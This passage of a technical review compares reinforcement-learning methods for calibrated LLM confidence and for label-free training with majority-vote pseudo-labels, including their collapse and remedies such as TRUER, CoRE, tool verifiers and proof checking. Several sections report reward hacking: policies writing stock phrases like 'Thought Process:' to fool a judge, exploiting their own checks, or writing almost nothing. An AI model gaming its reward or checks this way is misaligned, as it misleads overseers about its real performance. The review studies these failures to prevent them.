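Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, with its long-reasoning mode off, and tested it on five sets of mathematics problems. DCPO averaged 60.8 per cent accuracy, close to the 60.4 of a model trained on gold rewards, while RLCR averaged 56.5. On the 2024 AIME, DCPO scored 41.6, the gold-trained model 42.5 and RLCR 32.8. Part of RLCR's apparently lower accuracy may come from the prompt, because the gold-trained model's average also fell, to 57.4, when it had to state a confidence. The best evidence for separation is that removing it from DCPO lowered accuracy by 3.5 points and doubled the calibration error.

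In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained policies with different weights on the squared error in RLCR's reward, starting from zero. The results formed a trade-off curve between accuracy and calibration, and no weight consistently improved both over plain gold rewards.

Their alternative grades confidence during the reasoning. They cut each trace at several points and make the model answer immediately, several times, to estimate its chance of being right from there. A small network, the probe, predicts that chance from the model's internal state at each cut. The model receives a *margin* reward equal to the probe's average prediction at cuts where at least half of the forced answers were right, minus its average at the other cuts. If those averages are 0.75 and 0.40, the margin is 0.35. They add a tenth of the margin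 to a reward of 1 for a right final answer or −1 for a wrong one.

On its own, the margin would be a poor measure of calibration, because it is largest when the predictions are 0 and 1. When every cut is promising, it rewards the probe's certainty. A separate loss keeps the probe's predictions calibrated by training it with the logarithmic score on the forced answers.

The ablation suggests that grading the intermediate points mattered more than the margin. On the 2024 AIME, applying the squared error at every cut instead of only at the end of the trace lowered the calibration error from 0.224 to 0.064. Replacing the squared error with the margin lowered it to 0.061. The margin helped more on the 2025 AIME, where it lowered the calibration error from 0.171 to 0.123.

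Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, also use confidence in the reasoning, but have the policy state it in words. The policy reports one confidence in its reasoning, c_r, and another in its answer, c_a. The reward is RLCR's, applied to c_a, minus an extra penalty:

$$\lambda_{\text{pos}}(c_a-c_r)^2\ \text{ if right},\qquad \lambda_{\text{neg}}\,c_r^2\ \text{ if wrong}$$

A right answer gets the highest reward when the policy states the same confidence in its answer and its reasoning, and a wrong answer gets a larger penalty when the stated confidence in the reasoning is high. The combined reward is no longer proper. With both weights set to 1 and a 60 per cent chance of being right, the policy maximises its expected reward by stating a confidence of about 0.48 in the answer and 0.29 in the reasoning. RL-ARC therefore encourages some underconfidence, which can look like better calibration in a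 model that is otherwise overconfident. On unfamiliar subjects, it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's calibration error from RLCR's 0.20 to 0.16, but right answers had higher confidence than wrong ones in 54 per cent of comparisons under both methods. For that model, the gain seems to come from lower confidence overall. For Qwen3-8B, the share of comparisons in which the right answer had higher confidence rose from 66 to 69 per cent on unfamiliar subjects and from 76 to 83 per cent in mathematics.

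The next table compares all three methods with RLCR and gold rewards in mathematics. Each cell gives average accuracy in per cent, then calibration error.

| Experiment | Gold reward | RLCR | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues (DCPO), Qwen3-8B | 57.4; 0.37 | 56.5; 0.14 | 60.8; 0.13 |
| Wang, Zuo and colleagues (margin), DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 62.1; 0.13 | 61.0; 0.19 | 61.8; 0.09 |
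| Lee and Lee (RL-ARC), Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9; 0.40 | 54.8; 0.22 | 56.5; 0.18 |
| Lee and Lee (RL-ARC), Qwen3-8B | 66.6; 0.32 | 66.0; 0.16 | 66.1; 0.15 |
| Lee and Lee (RL-ARC), DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 59.5; 0.35 | 52.1; 0.29 | 56.7; 0.25 |

RLCR lowers accuracy by between 0.2 points, in Damani and colleagues' own mathematics experiment, and 7.4 points, on the distilled Llama model. DCPO doesn't lower it on average. Given this variation, the loss seems to be a side effect of sending one combined reward to every token, with a size that depends on the model and settings, rather than the result of a fundamental conflict between accuracy and calibration. The researchers who report the larger losses were proposing rivals to RLCR, and may have tuned it less carefully than their own methods.

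The calibration errors in the margin experiment are not fully comparable because they come from stated confidence for RLCR and from the probe for the other two methods. The untrained model's error was already 0.10 with a probe, so the margin reward mainly prevented the increase in calibration error that gold rewards caused.

### How often current models guess

Leading models still guess often. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks them factual questions on a broad range of topics and measures their "hallucination rate", or how often they guess when they don't know the answer. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the firm reported rates of 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. A model can know a lot and still guess often, since only one model answered a larger share of the questions correctly than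 GPT-6.2 Astra.

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a fall from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. In October it removed some questions from the test, added others and corrected faulty ones, so the later figure of 59 per cent doesn't show that the problem has grown again.

These figures do not show which training caused the guessing. Gold rewards that give no credit for declining to answer would encourage it, but so would RLCR, under which even an unlikely guess gets slightly more reward on average than "unknown". A high rate of guessing also doesn't prove poor calibration, because a model could guess at every question it can't answer and still be well calibrated if it stated a suitably low confidence each time.

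## Adding labels or checks from outside the model

Calibration rewards need a correct answer for every training question. Remedies for collapse need far fewer labels, and some need none. But a reward computed only from the policy's own output can't show that an answer the policy often gives is wrong, even if training on other problems sometimes corrects it.

In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) similarly concluded that methods without an external signal delay collapse but can't correct a systematically wrong consensus. They also found that a little outside checking closes most of the gap to gold rewards.

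### Rewording the question or slowing the labels

Co-rewarding, from Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, comes in two versions. One of them also asks the model a reworded form of each question. As He and colleagues write it, the reward for an answer a is

$$r=\mathbb{1}[a=m(x)]+\mathbb{1}[a=m(x')]$$

where m(x) is the majority answer to the original question, m(x′) is the majority answer to the reworded one, and each bracket counts 1 if the two match. Suppose five of eight rollouts answer 3 and the other three answer 1, but the majority answer to the reworded question is 1. Both answers then earn 1, every advantage is zero, and the policy doesn't learn the wrong answer. This helps with mistakes that depend on the wording. A mistaken method will often survive rewording, and its answer then earns 2. A policy that answers 1 to everything also earns 2 every time.

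The other version takes its pseudo-labels from a slowly updated copy of the policy. If the copy moves 1 per cent of the way towards the policy at each step, it needs 69 steps to close half the distance, so if the policy drifts towards one common answer, the labels eventually do too, but later. This is a compromise between current votes, which can feed a collapse, and frozen votes, which are stable but slow down learning.

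### How CoRE lets a minority answer win

Mehrish and Vascon (2026), in *CoRE*, replace the majority vote with a procedure that can pick a less common answer. It works on the 64 rollouts for one question:

1. Link two rollouts only if they end in the same answer. The link is stronger if their texts share more short character sequences.
2. Weaken the links of rollouts to which the policy gave a low average log-probability.
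3. Give every rollout an equal weight. Then repeatedly multiply each weight by the strength of that rollout's links to the others, relative to the average.
4. Take the answer with the most weight as the pseudo-label.

With x_i for the weight of rollout i and A for the table of link strengths, the third step is

$$x_i\leftarrow x_i\,\frac{(Ax)_i}{x^{\top}Ax}$$

Because every rollout starts with the same weight, larger groups start with an advantage. In a group of n rollouts with equal links of strength c, each rollout has total support proportional to (n − 1)c. For 8 right rollouts to beat 24 that share a wrong answer, their links must therefore be more than 23/7 (about 3.3) times as strong.

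Similar wording alone can't achieve this. With the paper's settings, the link strength before the confidence adjustment is 0.55 for texts with nothing in common and 1 for identical ones, so the ratio can't exceed about 1.8. The right rollouts also need higher confidence. A gap of δ in average log-probability multiplies the required ratio by e^(−δ/0.25). If the right rollouts are ahead by 0.31 nats per token, the required ratio falls from 3.3 to 0.95, and they win even with no advantage in wording. But by the same arithmetic, 8 confident wrong rollouts can beat 24 right ones.

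Mehrish and Vascon trained seven models on test questions, giving 42 combinations of model and test set. CoRE raised accuracy by 21.7 points on average, against 20.4 for majority voting. It beat voting in 27 combinations, lost in 13 and tied in 2. On the second-hardest level of MATH500, CoRE beat voting with all seven models, by 1.3 to 5.0 points, but it lost with six of the seven on MATH500 as a whole. On GPQA, Qwen3-8B reached 42.0 per cent with majority voting and 37.4 with CoRE.

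These runs provide little evidence about collapse, since they used small test sets on which ordinary voting is usually stable too. CoRE may also add a new way for collapse to happen. It rewards each rollout according to how closely its text resembles the winning group, so rewards can still differ when every rollout gives the same answer. Majority voting provides no training signal in that case, but CoRE would continue to favour the most typical wording.

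### Selecting which certainty signals to use

There is better evidence that the selective method of Lu and colleagues delays a decline in accuracy. It rewards a response only if it beats most of its peers at most points of their certainty rankings. Simpler changes to Intuitor didn't reproduce the selective method's stability. Rewarding the two most self-certain responses in each group brought Qwen3-1.7B to 75.9 per cent accuracy, but this then fell to 6.1 per cent. Keeping Intuitor's reward but discarding 40 per cent of responses at random gave a final accuracy of 15.1 per cent.

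However, the selection weakened during training. The responses it kept were 4.7 points more accurate than the whole batch early on, but only 2.2 points more accurate by the end.

On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, selective feedback averaged 39.2 per cent over twelve tests, compared with 36.1 for gold rewards. Certainty can't contain more information about correctness than the answer key does, so some of the lead must come from something else. One possible source is the method's rule of ignoring responses shorter than 550 tokens. In a separate comparison, adding only this rule to Intuitor raised final accuracy from 62.7 to 65.2 per cent, while the full method reached 72.7. The rule stops a policy from gaming the reward by writing almost nothing, but 550 tokens of predictable text with a wrong answer could still pass. Like the bonus for rare answers, selection can preserve a right answer but can't identify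 it.

### Using a few labels to stop or to correct the votes

The cheapest use of labels is to decide when to stop. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1 per cent of DAPO, about 174 problems, and stopped majority-vote training at the peak on those. Accuracy on AMC and both AIME tests peaked at nearly the same step, so the chosen checkpoint was close to the best on all three. (It could also serve as a starting point for gold training.)

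Stopping training early keeps the gains but does not correct any errors. Average accuracy on the held-out problems can also hide some of the damage. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of majority voting in which three models, taken together, lost the ability to solve 21.6 per cent of problems and gained it for 0.7 per cent, while pass@1 stayed flat or rose.

Labels can also replace votes during training. CARE, a method from Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), selects 20 per cent of the problems by estimating how reliable each vote is and how much a correction would help. The trainer then obtains correct answers for those problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, this prevented collapse, but labelling randomly chosen problems did not.

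The choice of which problems to label affects how many errors remain. Suppose the vote is wrong on 260 of 1,000 problems, about the rate one study found on MATH500. Labelling 200 problems at random corrects about 52 of those votes and leaves 208 wrong, while perfect targeting would leave 60. Real targeting falls short of that because CARE's estimates use features of the policy's own output, as *TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out. A wrong answer that the policy gives confidently every time may look reliable, even though this kind of error most needs a label.

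How often the outside signal arrives may also matter. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments with faulty checkers, when a perfect check was used at every tenth step, a plateau that would have been permanent only delayed improvement. Preventing a collapse took a perfect check at every second step, and even then the policy kept writing the phrase that fooled the faulty checker.

### Imperfect tools and formal proofs

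A tool can supply outside information without an answer key. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* uses a verifier that can use a tool, such as code execution, and gives extra votes to the rollouts the verifier approves. Gupta and Joshi report that only 25 to 39 per cent of its approvals were correct, yet the weighted vote beat ordinary majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and test. Discarding the rollouts that the verifier rejected made results worse.

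A verifier with such low precision can still give a useful signal when right answers are rare. If 15 per cent of rollouts are right, and a verifier approves 60 per cent of the right ones and 30 per cent of the wrong ones, only 26 per cent of its approvals are correct, even though it is twice as likely to approve a right rollout as a wrong one.

Suppose an approved rollout counts as four votes and a rejected one counts as one. If 12 rollouts share a wrong answer and the verifier approves 2 of them, that answer gets 18 votes. If 9 rollouts have the right answer and the verifier approves 4 of them, the right answer gets 21 votes and wins. Now suppose the verifier mistakenly rejects all 20 rollouts that have the right answer and approves 3 that share a wrong one. Discarding the rejected rollouts would make the wrong answer the label, but with weights the right answer still wins by 20 votes to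 12. A tool can't catch every error, though, because code that correctly computes the wrong formula will confirm the wrong answer.

Formal proof is a stricter check. JURY-RL (2026) accepts a majority answer only if the proof checker Lean verifies a proof of it. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 per cent over nine tests, compared with 35.56 per cent when trained with gold rewards. Lean guarantees only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which a program must first translate from the question. Gupta and Joshi report 84.5 per cent precision for the whole process, so about one accepted answer in six or seven is wrong.

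### A reward corrector trained on other problems

TRUER spends its labels before the main training begins. Shen and colleagues train a second model, the corrector, to score a solution from 0 to 9 for correctness. Its training reward is mainly

$$1-2\left(\frac{s}{9}-z\right)^2$$

where s is the score and z is 1 for a right solution and 0 for a wrong one. This is the squared-error rule from calibration training. For MATH500 they used labelled solutions to 124 problems and gave extra weight to popular wrong answers and rare right ones. They then froze the corrector and trained the policy on 370 other problems.

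During that training, the corrector examines one rollout with the most common answer. If the rollout scores at least 5, its answer becomes the pseudo-label. Otherwise, the corrector tries the second most common answer. If neither passes, every rollout earns 0 and the problem contributes no reward signal.

On one set of 92,160 responses, TRUER cut the number of wrongly rewarded responses from 4,012 to 1,081. Most of the improvement came from withholding rewards, as TRUER removed 357 wrong labels and corrected only 48. A rule that used no labels and required the leading answer to be ten votes ahead removed about as many wrong rewards, but it left 1,714 groups to learn from, compared with 2,105 for TRUER.

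The table shows pass@1, in per cent, on the training questions. The middle column shows majority-vote training extended to match TRUER's computing time, excluding the time spent training the corrector.

| Policy and questions | Votes | Votes, equal computing time | TRUER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, AMC | 56.1 | 59.1 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2024 | 20.2 | 23.8 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, AMC | 79.7 | 78.5 | 82.3 |
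| Qwen3-4B, hardest MATH problems | 79.8 | 80.4 | 80.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AMC | 49.5 | 47.5 | 60.2 |

Longer majority-vote training closes most of the gap in three rows, though not for Llama. The labels also explain only part of the improvement. On AMC, Qwen3-1.7B reached 59.2 per cent with a Qwen3-4B corrector that had not been trained to correct, almost the same as with the trained corrector. Much of the outside information there was what the larger model had already learned. Training the corrector mattered more when it was no larger than the policy. On the AIME, an untrained 1.7B corrector lowered accuracy to 19.0 per cent, and a trained one raised it to 21.5.

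TRUER can help a policy learn the right answer when only a minority of its initial attempts give it. When asked for the smallest integer at which √(x − 1)/(x − 2) is defined, the policy at first mostly answered 3. The corrector rejected 3 and accepted the right answer, 1, at three updates, and the trained policy was right in 24 of 32 attempts. When trained with votes alone, the policy answered 3 every time. On another problem, the corrector rejected the wrong majority answer eight times but never found a replacement, and the policy never learned the right answer. On a third problem, the corrector rejected one wrong answer but gave another the top score of 9.

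A frozen corrector also gives the policy a fixed target to exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that accepted stock openings as solutions. A policy trained on its verdicts learned to write "Thought Process:" in 94 per cent of its outputs. TRUER's runs lasted at most 240 updates in the main comparison, which may be too few for such behaviour to appear.

### When a model can check its own work

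In the number game Countdown, players combine three or four given numbers to reach a target. With 4, 7, 8 and 25 and a target of 80, one solution is (25 − 7) × 4 + 8. Four numbers give 7,680 expressions to search (24 orders × 64 choices of operations × 5 ways to place the brackets), but checking one expression takes only three operations.

He and colleagues used this difference to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 Countdown problems. The policy wrote a solution, then judged it under a separate checking prompt, and the verdict was the reward. Reward accuracy (the share of verdicts that were correct) fell near step 200 as the policy began to exploit its own checks, then recovered and settled above 50 per cent. True reward rose throughout. Both models did better than when trained on length-normalised log-probability.

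The steady rise in true reward is stronger evidence than the recovery in reward accuracy. A checker that approved every answer would be right exactly as often as the policy, so its accuracy would rise whenever the policy improved.

Such a poor checker can still provide a useful training signal as long as its errors are random, like the flipped rewards in Wilson and colleagues' experiment. If it approves 90 per cent of right solutions and 60 per cent of wrong ones, a right solution still receives 0.3 more reward on average. That advantage disappears if the policy learns to write wrong solutions that pass.

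The checking prompt also mattered. The 1.7B base model learned with only one of two prompts, but its instruction-tuned version rose from above 60 per cent to above 80 per cent with either.

Countdown is an unusually favourable case, and a short program could check its answers perfectly. Many questions have no such shortcut. To check a count of the perfect squares below 2023 that are divisible by 5, a model more or less has to count them again, and it may repeat its mistake. Checking also gets harder as the errors become more plausible. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a verifier without reference answers rejected 68 per cent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 per cent from a strong one. It also rejected 49.0 per cent of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6 per cent for the easiest quarter.

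Shafayat and colleagues define a positive *generation–verification gap* as one where choosing among several samples is more accurate than taking one at random. A majority vote can meet this definition without checking whether any answer is right. Outside checks also have to begin before the policy collapses, while its samples still include right answers.

### What each remedy costs and leaves open

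| Remedy | Correct answers needed | Reported result | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-rewarding | None | Delays collapse | The same wrong answer to both wordings, or a copy that catches up |
| CoRE | None | 1.3 points above votes on average | Confident wrong answers; near-identical traces |
| Selective internal feedback | None | Lost 4 points late in a run where Intuitor lost 44 | Long, predictable wrong responses |
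| Early stopping | About 174 | Kept the peak, about 75% of the gold run's final accuracy | Errors learned before the peak |
| Targeted labels | 20% of problems | Prevented collapse | Wrong answers that look reliable |
| Tool-weighted votes | None | Beat votes in all 15 comparisons | Code that repeats the faulty reasoning |
| Proof checking | None | Within 0.2 points of gold for one model | A formal statement that doesn't match the question |
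| TRUER | 30 to 130 problems, where reported | From 0.8 to more than 10 points above votes | Text that the frozen corrector wrongly approves |
| Self-checking on Countdown | None | True reward rose throughout | Wrong solutions that pass the model's own check |

The table can't be used to rank the remedies because the results come from different models and tests. It also omits the obvious alternative for anyone with a hundred labelled problems, training the policy on them directly. Rahman and colleagues got a large gain from training with gold rewards on eight problems, though some of it probably came from formatting. Shen and colleagues compared TRUER with majority voting and with gold rewards on the target questions, but not with gold rewards on the problems they had already labelled.
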